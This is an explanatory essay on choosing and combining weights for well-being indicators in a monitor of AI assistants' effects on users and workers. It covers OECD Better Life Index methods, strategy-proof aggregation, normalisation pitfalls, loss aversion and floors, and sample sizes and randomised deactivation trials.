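The answers were far more lopsided than Better Life Index ratings. Aspects related to family well-being, financial stability and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times as much per point as the average aspect. Life satisfaction, near the top of the OECD ranking, was worth only about twice the average. Some of this may reflect what respondents thought they ought to say, since their children's health ranked first and signs of status ranked near the bottom. But when Benjamin and colleagues measured how socially desirable each answer was, social desirability explained only 15% of the variation between aspects.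 As in the OECD data, people differed far more within demographic groups than between them. The respondents came from an online work platform and were not representative of the US population.

Choices and ratings may even disagree about whether people give more weight to what they lack. Among about 4,000 users of the Better Life Index who answered extra questions, people who were more satisfied with a dimension usually gave it more weight, except for income and the environment. In the choice experiment, people with a low level of an aspect tended to place a high value on one more point of it, especially for aspects such as health that people can't easily improve. Both findings can be true, because a healthy person may call health very important and still gain little from slightly better health. A monitor tracks changes, so its weights should reflect the value of a change, which choices come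 closer to measuring than ratings do.

The weights also depend on whom people are choosing for. In a 2014 survey by some of the same researchers, described by Balestra and colleagues, about 4,600 Americans made similar choices. Political rights and compassion towards the poor gained importance when they voted on national policies instead of choosing for themselves. Decancq and Watson used a similar method to compare Belgium and Colombia, and found that men put less weight on health than women in Belgium but more in Colombia. Anyone monitoring several countries would have to repeat the exercise in each.

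**Life-satisfaction regressions.** Respondents report how satisfied they are and describe their circumstances, and a statistical model estimates how much each circumstance contributes. *The value of health*, for example, uses the equation

*W* = β₀ + β₁ log *Y* + β₂*H* + β₃*X* + error,

where *W* is well-being, *Y* is household income, *H* is health and *X* stands for other characteristics. The coefficients β show how much *W* changes with each of them. A monitor could put its four dimensions on the right-hand side, on a common scale, and divide each coefficient by the sum of the four to get weights.

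This method is usually used to value things that have no market price. In an example from *Valuing disaster risk reduction neighborhood interventions in informal settlements*, a 20% lower risk of disaster raises someone's life satisfaction by one point, and so does 10,000 dollars of extra income, so the method values the lower risk at 10,000 dollars. Clark and Oswald, who introduced the approach, found that losing a job hurt people more through its psychological effects than through the lost pay, so a monitor that measured only wages would miss the larger harm.

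This method's great advantage is that people can't exaggerate their weights, because nobody asks for them. But the weights can reflect correlation rather than cause, since cheerful people may both enjoy their jobs more and report higher satisfaction. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* adds that a step from 6 to 7 may not mean the same to different people, although researchers routinely average such scores as if it did. If Benjamin and colleagues are right that people want many things more than life satisfaction, weights from these regressions will leave out part of what people care about.

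A citizens' panel brings together a few dozen people, ideally chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. This suits questions that people tend to judge poorly at first, such as what a decline in reading skills at 15 means for someone at 30. France held a broader public consultation before choosing ten indicators of national progress, on which the government must report to Parliament every year. That process settled which indicators to show but not how much each should count. A panel could both choose indicators and weight them for an AI monitor, but thirty people can't represent the spread of opinion among 800,000 users, so a panel is better suited to checking survey weights than to replacing them.

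### Asking lay people about AI

Researchers, mostly from one team, have some experience with lay ratings of AI's effects. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms that generative AI might cause through the news media. In earlier work, people had scored these harms from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. To rank the harms, the researchers gave severity a weight of 0.4 and the other three criteria 0.2 each.

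An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with lower-ranked harms that seemed more open to a policy response. One of the harms removed was changes to people's job roles, which is close to what happens to the customer-service workers in the invented case. The replacement made sense for a project about policy, but a monitor that did the same would stop measuring a harm because it was hard to fix.

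Participants then read short stories about the harms and proposed who should do what about them. After the researchers merged duplicates, 228 proposals remained, and a second group of participants rated them for agreement and priority.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combined such ratings with other information. They scored each package of policies as

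*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*,

where *M* is the expected reduction in harm, *C* is the cost and *D* is support among lay people. A language model aligned to lay people's scores estimated *M*, and the research team judged *C*. Support for a proposal is its average priority (1 to 3) times its average agreement (1 to 7). The proposal that news publishers be open about their use of AI, for instance, got 2.82 × 7 = 19.74.

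The choice of α, β and γ greatly changed the results. With equal balance, the search selected only a few cheap and popular policies, while an emphasis on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. Lay people had supplied the proposals and the support scores, but the researchers controlled how much that support counted. An AI company could misuse this control by running a large public survey and then giving the answers a small weight. A monitor that claims to use elicited weights should publish every weight in the calculation, including those its own staff chose.

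### Who should set the weights

Weights are judgments about what matters in somebody's life, and the person living that life has the best claim to make them. Affected people also know things that outsiders miss. A customer-service worker knows what it is like to take nothing but angry calls all day, whereas an expert may think of it as a change in the mix of tasks. Barnett and colleagues add that the experts who assess AI's risks often work for the companies that profit from it.

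One objection is that people's stated wishes are a poor guide to their welfare. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of the reasons for collecting preferences, describes a long tradition that measures social value by how well people feel. People make inconsistent choices and sometimes fail to learn from experience, so satisfying their preferences may not make them happier. Preferences can also adapt to circumstances, as *Determinants of Well-Being* notes. Workers who have spent two years on dull calls might stop expecting a good job and rate job quality as less important, so the monitor would give less weight to the harm they had suffered.

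Expert weights could avoid this. Experts can also account for effects that respondents don't foresee, which matters a lot when the respondents are teenagers. But experts disagree too. When the members of Barnett's team independently judged what each policy would cost, their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.481). Cost is largely a factual matter, so experts would probably agree even less on how much friendship counts relative to free time.

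Equal weights are cheap and easy to explain, and nobody can lobby respondents to change them. But they depend on how the designers divide up the list, so they are less neutral than they look. In the invented case, each of the four dimensions would get 0.25. If the designers split job quality into pay and working conditions, each of the five dimensions would get 0.20, and job quality would count for 0.40 in total, though nobody decided it should. The OECD partly avoids this problem by averaging the indicators within each dimension, so that extra indicators don't add to the dimension's weight, but the number of dimensions is still a judgment.

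Much of the disagreement is about whether a dashboard weight can be correct. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe an experiment in which about 800 visitors to an English country fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median (middle) guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List prove that a median becomes more accurate as the group grows under ideal conditions, which include that people guess independently and are each reasonably competent.

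A group of people with different priorities probably has no single correct weight for free time, so asking more of them measures their opinions more precisely without bringing anyone closer to a right answer. Experts know more about factual questions, such as how lost skills affect later earnings. They should supply those facts before respondents answer, and respondents should decide how much the facts matter. The monitor can publish a result with equal weights next to the main one so that readers can see whether the verdict changes.

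### When exaggeration pays

Some people may stop answering honestly if they know that their answers affect a published result. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes a voter who wants to split a budget 60/40 and expects most others to favour the second option. If the organisers average the proposals, asking for 100/0 should bring the result closer to the split she wants.

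The same thing can happen with the invented weights. Suppose one adult user, one teenager and one customer-service worker form a panel of three, and the monitor averages their weights. The worker wants 0.50 on job quality, but the average is 0.25. Across all four dimensions, the gaps between the average and the weights she wants add up to 0.50. If she reports a weight of 1 on job quality and 0 on everything else, the average for job quality rises to 0.42, and the gaps between the new average and the weights she actually wants add up to 0.20.

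| Dimension | Worker's true weights | Average if all are honest | Average if the worker exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Skills | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Social connections | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Job quality | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Total distance from true weights | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The other panel members can also put all their weight on their favourite dimension. If all three do, free time, social connections and job quality each get a weight of one third, and skills gets zero, although every member wanted to give it at least 0.20.

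A median removes the incentive to exaggerate when there is only one number to decide, because someone whose answer is already above the median can't raise the median by answering higher. But the medians of several weights may not sum to 1. For this panel, they are 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, which sum to 0.80. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another, no rule can always give consistent results, treat respondents and competing opinions equally, and prevent anyone from pulling a single number towards their own view by lying.

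Freeman and colleagues get around this by asking for slightly less. Under their rules, a lie may bring one weight closer to what the liar wants, but it moves the other weights away by at least as much in total. One of these rules, which they call independent markets, works as follows for *n* respondents:

1. For each dimension, add *n* + 1 artificial answers, called phantoms, at 0, *t*, 2*t* and so on up to *nt*, with none above 1.
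2. Take the median of the real and artificial answers together.
3. Start with *t* at 0 and raise it until the medians of all the dimensions sum to 1.

With three panel members, there are four phantoms. At *t* = 0.25 they are 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The real answers for job quality are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50, so the combined list is 0, 0.10, 0.15, **0.25**, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, with a median of 0.25. The other three dimensions also have medians of 0.25, so the weights sum to 1 and the procedure stops. The four weights are equal by coincidence. If the worker now puts all her weight on job quality, she gains nothing, because all the medians stay at 0.25.

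The proof that this always works has two steps. First, if the phantoms stay fixed, a lie can only push a median away from what the liar wants. Second, the phantoms then have to move so that the weights sum to 1 again, and that move can undo at most as much damage as the lie did.

Freeman and colleagues also show that the rule produces the same result as a voting game in which each voter gives every option between 0 and 1 credit, the final shares are proportional to the total credits, and everyone plays as well as possible. Apart from the length of the scale, this game is a rating survey in which the organisers add up the raw ratings. The rule therefore produces the outcome that perfect strategists would reach in such a survey, without respondents having to strategise.

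Independent markets is also *proportional*, which means that if 60% of people want all the weight on one dimension and 40% want it all on another, the dimensions get 0.60 and 0.40. But it is not *Pareto optimal*, because it can return weights when others would be better for someone and worse for nobody. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people want (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the rule returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) would be closer to what the second person wants and no further from what the other two want.

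Another truthful rule picks the weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers. It is Pareto optimal but not proportional, because majorities dominate it. If 100 people want all the weight on free time and 99 want it all on job quality, free time gets all the weight. The rule would therefore be a poor choice for a monitor meant to notice harm to minorities. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof by Brandt and colleagues that no rule can be truthful, Pareto optimal and proportional.

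De Berg and colleagues also calculate how far truthful rules must differ from the average. They consider rules that treat all respondents and all dimensions alike, and whose results change only slightly when an answer changes slightly. With *m* dimensions, there are answers for which every such rule misses the average by (*m* − 1)/(2*m*) on at least one weight. For four dimensions that is 0.375, more than most of the weights in the invented case. This is a worst case, but the panel above came within 0.02 of the average on every dimension.

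Truthfulness also depends on the assumption that people want the smallest total distance between the final weights and their own, across all dimensions. A worker who cares only about the weight on job quality might still gain by lying about the rest. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (2024) proves that with just two dimensions, only one rule is both truthful and proportional, even under very general assumptions about preferences.

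In a large survey, one person's lie hardly matters, because one respondent in 1,000 can move an average weight by at most 0.001. Campaigns are a bigger worry. If a union advised its members to put all their weight on job quality and a tenth of the workers did so, the group's average weight on job quality would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The guarantee from Freeman and colleagues covers one person lying alone, so it wouldn't necessarily protect against a campaign by a union or a developer.

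Random invitations are probably the better defence, because a campaign can flood an open website like the Better Life Index but can't choose who receives an invitation. Averages also have an advantage when people are honest. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026), a study of exaggeration under averaging, notes that a weighted average is the best possible estimate under standard statistical assumptions. A reasonable monitor would invite people at random, average their individual weights within each group, and calculate the independent-markets result as a check. If the two results differ widely, its staff should look for a cluster of respondents who put all their weight on one dimension.

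## Combining indicators and weights into a reading

The OECD's Better Life Index combines 24 indicators and the eleven weights a visitor chooses into one score per country, using three steps of simple, public arithmetic.

1. **Normalise each indicator.** The worst country gets 0, the best gets 1, and the formula (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) places the others in between. Where a higher figure is worse, as with homicides, the site subtracts the result from 1.
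2. **Average within each dimension.** All indicators in a dimension count equally. A country that scores 0.8 on employment, 0.5 on the gender wage gap and 0.2 on long working hours gets 0.5 for work and job quality.
3. **Add up the dimensions.** The site multiplies each dimension's score by the visitor's weight and adds the results.

For the visitor who rates knowledge and skills 10 and the ten other dimensions 5 each, a country that scores 0.9 on knowledge and skills and 0.6 on each of the others gets 10/60 × 0.9 + 50/60 × 0.6 = 0.65.

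A dimension's real influence can differ from its stated weight. *OECD's "Better life index"* (Kasparian and Rolland, 2012), a critique of the index's first edition, points out that the average of several indicators rarely reaches 0 or 1, because few countries are best or worst on all of them. A dimension with three indicators therefore separates countries less than an equally weighted dimension with one.

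Missing data are another problem. About 8% of the figures in the index are estimates that fill gaps. An AI monitor needs a rule for gaps too, because leaving out a bad result raises an average. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that beats 90% of its rivals on two tests and none on a third. Its average is 60%, so it ranks below a model that beats 80% on all three. If the first model's result on the third test is missing, its average is 90% and it ranks above the second model.

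### Scores that depend on the competition

A bigger problem is that scaling against the best and worst performers can exaggerate small differences. In the first edition of the index, Mexico scored 0 for leisure and personal care time, although people there had only about two hours a week less than people in the best countries. All the countries had similar figures, so the formula stretched a small gap over the whole scale. Competing chat assistants may be at least as similar as these countries were.

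Kasparian and Rolland also show that a third country can change the order of two others. The same can happen with AI systems. In the invented comparison below, users of three assistants report their free time and take a skills test, and the two dimensions have equal weights. Free time for Assistant C's users then rises from 3 hours to 4, while nothing changes for A or B.

| Assistant | Free time (hours) | Skills (out of 100) | Index scaled to best and worst | Index with fixed reference points |
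|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 58 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| B | 4.5 | 62 | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| C | 3.0 → 4.0 | 52 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.40 |

On the relative scale, B loses its lead over A because C improved. C still scores 0 because it is still the worst. If all three assistants lowered their users' skills by five points, no relative score would change. This is a serious flaw in a monitor, because a harm that every product causes is probably the one that most needs attention.

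Existing AI leaderboards have similar problems, because adding one model can change how the others rank. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a benchmark that tests language models in 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a ranking based on users' votes moved six other models up by one to three places.

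Ranking models by which one wins on more measures can also fail to produce a consistent order. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, which forms a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 subjects. They also identify patterns in the data that rule out cycles, and one such pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

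Fixed reference points make a score depend only on the people it describes. The monitor's designers decide in advance which levels count as 0 and 1, and keep those levels when products are added or removed. In the table, free time is scored from 0 at 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 at 6 hours, and the skills test from 0 at 20 points to 1 at 100. One of the UN group's proposals similarly sets a reference value at the global median in a base year and then holds it constant. *Review and Improvements on OECD Better Life Index* (Koronakos, Smirlis and colleagues, 2018) uses the highest and lowest values from 2013 to 2017 instead of one year's, which smooths the scale, but a new record high or low would still change it.

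### The invented case: pooling decides the sign

The monitor in the invented case uses fixed reference points for all four dimensions. To isolate the effect of the weights, its staff first average the changes across the three groups, counting each group equally, then apply each set of weights to that same result.

| Dimension | Level scored 0 | Level scored 1 | Average change | Normalised change |
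|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 2 h 40 min | 6 h | +20 minutes | +0.10 |
| Skills | 20 | 100 | −3.3 points | −0.04 |
| Social connections | 40% | 95% | −2.7 percentage points | −0.05 |
| Job quality | 20 | 100 | −5 points | −0.06 |

With the adult users' weights, the index changes by

0.40 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.04 − 0.20 × 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.06 = +0.011.

The other weights give quite different answers.

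| Weights | Change in the index |
|---|---|
| Adult users' | +0.011 |
| Teenage users' | −0.018 |
| Customer-service workers' | −0.038 |
| All three groups pooled equally | −0.015 |
| Groups pooled by size (80%, 15%, 5%) | +0.004 |

The assistant has made life slightly better or slightly worse, depending on how the monitor pools the groups. Pooling by size gives every person the same influence. Pooling equally keeps a large group from outweighing a small one, but it gives each worker 16 times the influence of each adult user. The result of equal pooling also depends on how the designers divide people into groups. If they split the adult users into six age bands with identical weights, it would give +0.001 instead of −0.015.

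The reference points can also change the sign of the result. If the free-time range were twice as wide, the gain of 20 minutes would count as 0.05 instead of 0.10, and the result with the adult users' weights would be −0.009. A reference range therefore works like a second weight. The designers should fix the ranges before they see any results, and ask people how much a change across each range would matter to them.

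Averaging the changes first also hides who experienced them. Job quality improved for adult users, and the workers gained no free time. A better calculation applies each group's weights to that group's own changes.

| Group | Change in the index, own weights and own changes |
|---|---|
| Adult users | +0.063 |
| Teenage users | −0.036 |
| Customer-service workers | −0.127 |
| Pooled equally | −0.034 |
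| Pooled by size | +0.038 |

The gap between the groups is now much wider, and the two pooled figures still have opposite signs.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that most people would not accept a plain average. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* reports an experiment with 297 people in the UK. Acting as policymakers, participants could give everyone the same life or choose a policy that made some people's lives better and others' worse, without knowing which group they would be in. The survey started with even odds of the worse outcome and lowered them, to one in a million if necessary, until the participant accepted the gamble.

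In choices that didn't involve death, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to it than to risks in their own lives. Political views made no detectable difference. The researchers then applied these preferences to UK data, in which average life satisfaction was 7.45 out of 10. Depending on the calculation, the actual, unequal distribution was worth as much as everyone having a life satisfaction of between 5.69 and 6.99, which is 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average. Part of this gap may come from people overestimating small risks. A typical correction for that reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

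The median participant counted a loss about four times as heavily as a gain of similar size. In the invented case, when the groups are pooled by size, the adult users' gain adds 0.050 to the total and the other two groups' losses subtract 0.012. Losses would have to count about 4.2 times as much as gains to cancel the benefit, so participants like these might split nearly evenly on whether the assistant had done more good than harm. The comparison is rough because the experiment was about hypothetical lives and overall life satisfaction. Using an average with no allowance for inequality is itself a moral position, which apparently few people share.

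### Compensation and floors

A weighted sum also lets a gain in one dimension make up for any loss in another. The ratio of the weights determines how large the gain must be. The workers' job quality fell by 18 points, or 0.225 on the normalised scale. An extra 17 minutes of free time a day would make up for that loss under the adult users' weights, but under the workers' own weights it would take 3 hours 45 minutes, which is more than the whole free-time scale.

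The UN group describes an environmental version of the problem, which it calls a "sustainability mirage". A country can run down its natural capital while its total wealth looks healthy, because other kinds of capital are growing. The group's dashboard tracks the state of the planet separately so that growth in other capital can't hide the damage.

Kasparian and Rolland note that averaging allows countries with very uneven results to rank well. Two alternatives favor balanced scores. A *geometric mean* raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies these together. For two equally weighted scores, this is the square root of their product. A *minimum rule* uses only the lowest score.

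| Free time | Job quality | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

With the geometric mean, the worse the weaker dimension gets, the more the other must improve to make up for a further drop. In the second row, offsetting a small drop in job quality takes a gain in free time about four times as large. Enough free time can still make up for almost any loss in job quality, unless job quality reaches 0, which makes the whole index 0. The choice of zero point is therefore very important. In the invented case, using the geometric mean makes little difference to the workers' index. With their own weights, it falls by 28%, compared with 26% for the ordinary weighted average.

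The minimum rule prevents high scores in some dimensions from offsetting a low score in another, but it also makes the overall score depend only on the worst dimension. If job quality is the lowest at 0.20, a large improvement in free time or skills doesn't change the overall score.

A floor is a more practical compromise. The monitor calculates the index as usual but reports a breach whenever a group falls below a set level in any dimension, whatever the total. If the floor for job quality is 50 out of 100, the workers, at 42, are below it, and no amount of free time for adult users can cancel the breach. The monitor has to apply the floor to each group, because the average for everyone is well above 50. A floor also limits one form of gaming, in which a developer offsets a serious harm with easy gains elsewhere.

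Floors also have weaknesses. With a floor of 40 for skills, the teenagers' drop from 50 to 44 would go unreported, so a monitor should also flag any group that falls too far from its baseline. When a score is near the floor, sampling error alone can produce a breach or hide one. The main difficulty is choosing the level, because a floor that is too high would produce constant alarms that people would soon ignore.

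### How much the weights matter

The weights determine the sign of the result in the invented case, but they usually matter much less in rankings of countries. Kasparian and Rolland found that 16 of the 34 countries in the first Better Life Index could come first under some set of weights. But when they tried more than 430 million random sets, Canada came first in 47%, Australia in 39% and Sweden in 10%. The other 13 countries shared the remaining 4% or so. Japan could come first with finely tuned weights, but no higher than twelfth with the whole-number ratings from 0 to 5 that the website then accepted.

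Comparisons between pairs of countries were just as stable. In about half of the 528 pairs, no set of weights could reverse the order. Only 33 pairs were close to even, with each country ahead for 40% to 60% of the weights. The OECD's choice of indicators had largely settled the ranking before visitors set any weights, although the OECD told them it was not deciding what makes for a better life.

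Because random weights don't reflect people's own priorities, *Is the Grass Always Greener on the Other Side of the fence?* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2017) also ranked 36 countries using 92,980 sets of weights from visitors to the site. It compared rankings based on random weights, all visitors' weights, and only the weights of visitors from the country in question. The rankings were strongly correlated, but the most common rank of 17 countries changed between versions. The United States dropped from second to seventh, and Spain ranked anywhere from first to 35th depending on which visitor's weights were used.

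The rankings changed less overall than these examples suggest. The median rank of the United States was seventh in all three versions, and Spain's was 19th. Apart from the United States, no country's most common rank moved by more than three places. One reason is that visitors' average weights were close to equal. Koronakos and colleagues list national averages for each dimension that range from 6.1% to 12.7%, where equal weights would be 9.1%.

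Weights from other sources might change the results more. *What matters most to people around the world?* (Resce and Maynard, 2018) weighted the dimensions by how often people mentioned them on Twitter during one month in 2017, which changed both scores and rankings. Tweet frequency is a poor measure of how much a subject matters in people's lives, but the result shows that the stability depends partly on where the weights come from. The weights from the choice experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, for instance, were much less even.

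### Why AI may be different

Country rankings are probably stable mainly because rich countries are usually also healthier, safer and better educated. A country that is ahead on nearly every indicator will rank ahead with almost any weights.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Take two indicators with the same spread and a correlation of *r*. One index gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another reverses the weights. The correlation between the two indexes is

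(0.32 + 0.68*r*) / (0.68 + 0.32*r*).

| Correlation between the indicators | Correlation between the two indexes |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 |

Even opposite weights produce nearly the same ranking when the indicators have a strong positive correlation, but the two rankings have almost nothing in common when one indicator tends to be high where the other is low.

AI systems may well produce the second situation, because a single feature can cause both a gain and a loss. An assistant that writes a teenager's essay saves her time, but she loses the practice of writing it. If the products that save the most time also weaken skills the most, no product will be best at both, and the ranking will depend on the weights. But better-designed assistants could be better in every dimension, in which case the weights would matter as little as they do for countries. A monitor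 should calculate these correlations from its own data once it covers enough systems.

Correlation between indicators also affects how much each one influences a ranking. Suppose an index gives equal weights to three indicators with the same spread, two of which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with the third. The two related indicators each account for 39% of the variation in the index, and the third for 22%. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes this effect as a set of implicit weights. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared stated weights with actual influence in six indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found large differences. In many cases, no set of positive weights could give the indicators the importance that the designers had announced.

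The stated weights still determine how much of a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another. But a monitor that tells workers "job quality counts for half" should also check how much of the difference between systems comes from job quality. Job quality may explain almost none of that difference if all the systems do about equally badly on it.

Some researchers give each country the weights that maximize its score instead of asking for weights, a method known as "benefit of the doubt". Koronakos and colleagues object that the resulting scores have no common basis for comparison. The method would create a more serious problem for AI, because a developer whose product damaged social connections would automatically get a low weight on them.

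### A dashboard or a headline number

A dashboard can't show whether people are better off overall, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP gives further reasons for publishing a single number alongside it. GDP is powerful partly because it is a single figure that is easy to communicate and compare over time. A headline number for well-being could focus public debate and make governments more accountable. It would also make trade-offs visible, since its designers would have to publish their weights, whereas each reader of a dashboard weighs the indicators privately.

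The argument against a single number is that there is no agreed way to calculate it, and different methods can give very different results. Even combining income with inequality requires a judgment about how bad inequality is. The group recommended developing a few headline indicators, but after long discussions its members couldn't agree on any, so they published two illustrations instead. One adjusts household income for inequality. The other makes the same adjustment and then lowers the result for each further dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which a country falls short of a benchmark. The group says researchers have estimated weights for life expectancy based on people's preferences, but have yet to do this for several other dimensions.

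Experts with decades of national statistics couldn't agree on a single number, so the designers of an AI monitor are unlikely to find one that everyone accepts. They may still need a short summary, because journalists and buyers will otherwise make up their own totals or rely on letter grades from behaviour tests.

The monitor can reasonably report one number per group, using that group's own weights, and note any breach of a floor next to it. For the invented assistant, the published summary would be +0.063 for adult users, −0.036 for teenagers and −0.127 for customer-service workers, whose job quality is below the floor. If a regulator insists on a single figure, the monitor can give the range from −0.034 to +0.038 and explain that the sign depends on whether each group or each person counts equally.

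## Separating an AI system's effect from other causes

The readings for the invented assistant compare people's lives before its release with their lives a year later, but many other things can change in that time. Rents may go up, employers may change workers' hours, or a bad flu season may keep people at home.

An AI system's effect is hardest to isolate in national indicators. Anything that happens in a country can affect them, including several competing AI systems that the same people may use. They also average users with everyone else, which dilutes any effect on users.

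Several UN indicators lag by two to four years, so a monitor that used them today would be describing life in 2022 to 2024. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants new figures at least once a year, and notes that GDP is influential partly because it comes out every quarter. Many countries don't yet produce regular figures on subjective well-being or social cohesion, which a chat assistant probably affects sooner than it affects life expectancy.

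### How many people a survey needs

Faster surveys would not be enough, because the effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Researchers usually express effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants' initial scores averaged 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points.

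Suppose a study compares *n* people who use a system with *n* people who don't. The required sample follows from three steps.

1. Even if the system does nothing, the two averages will differ by chance. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations.
2. The usual two-sided 5% test counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. For that, the true effect *d* has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

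Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

If a tenth of the population uses a system that shifts its users' well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, the population average moves by only 0.01, and a national survey needs about 157,000 people in each wave to detect the change. The OECD's poll on digital technology had about 1,000 respondents in most countries. Two polls of that size could detect a national shift of about 0.125 standard deviations, which would require an effect of 1.25 among users. Even a survey large enough to detect the smaller shift could not establish what caused it.

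Comparing users directly with similar non-users takes far fewer people. If the invented assistant lowers the share of teenagers who often see friends or family from 80% to 76%, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting this would take about 1,570 teenagers who use the assistant and as many who don't.

A real study may need fewer or more people than the formula gives. Surveying the same people before and after removes much of the spread between them. If their two scores have a correlation of *r*, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts 1,570 people to about 565. Participants who ignore their instructions increase the required sample. If a fifth of one group does so, the measured effect shrinks to 0.8 of the true one, and the study needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many people.

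Testing four dimensions in three groups produces 12 results in every round, which also raises the risk of false alarms. If the assistant had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the threshold by 12 keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.1 from 1,570 to about 2,750 per group.

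### Paying users to stop

The most reliable way to find an AI system's effect is to choose at random who uses it. Two large groups chosen this way start out alike in income, mood and almost everything else, and the same economy and weather affect both. Most people who want a chat assistant already have one, so researchers have begun paying users to give it up for a while.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). The one-day break was meant to make both groups feel they were in the same kind of study and to keep the comparison group from dropping out.

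Loneliness fell by 0.099 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also reported more social support and more in-person contact, but there was no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so having treated it as a friend probably does not explain the result. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.164.

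This is unusually direct evidence about established users, but the loneliness result is not very secure. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, about three times the 0.099 they found. By the simple formula for comparing two groups, detecting an effect that small takes about 1,600 people per group, although surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number. A larger share of people also finished in the two-week group (85.9%) than in the one-day group (74.3%), which could distort the comparison if those who left differed in loneliness, though an analysis that corrected for dropout gave similar results. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so the trial excluded people who would have demanded more, perhaps because AI helps them most.

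Zhao and colleagues did not need OpenAI's help to run their study. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which included those on other devices. They had to rely on what participants told them about using other assistants on a phone.

A trial large enough to detect smaller effects is hard to run without the company's help. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), Meta drew a random sample of users, placed invitations at the top of their feeds, deactivated accounts and supplied internal data. The independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Anyone monitoring an AI system should insist on the same terms.

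The trial had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% stayed off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest stayed off for one week. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Adapted to groups of unequal size, the formula gives the smallest effects these samples could reliably detect as about 0.045 for Facebook and 0.05 for Instagram. The Instagram result was below its threshold, and it was no longer significant once Allcott and colleagues corrected for the 61 outcomes in their wider study. The average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much.

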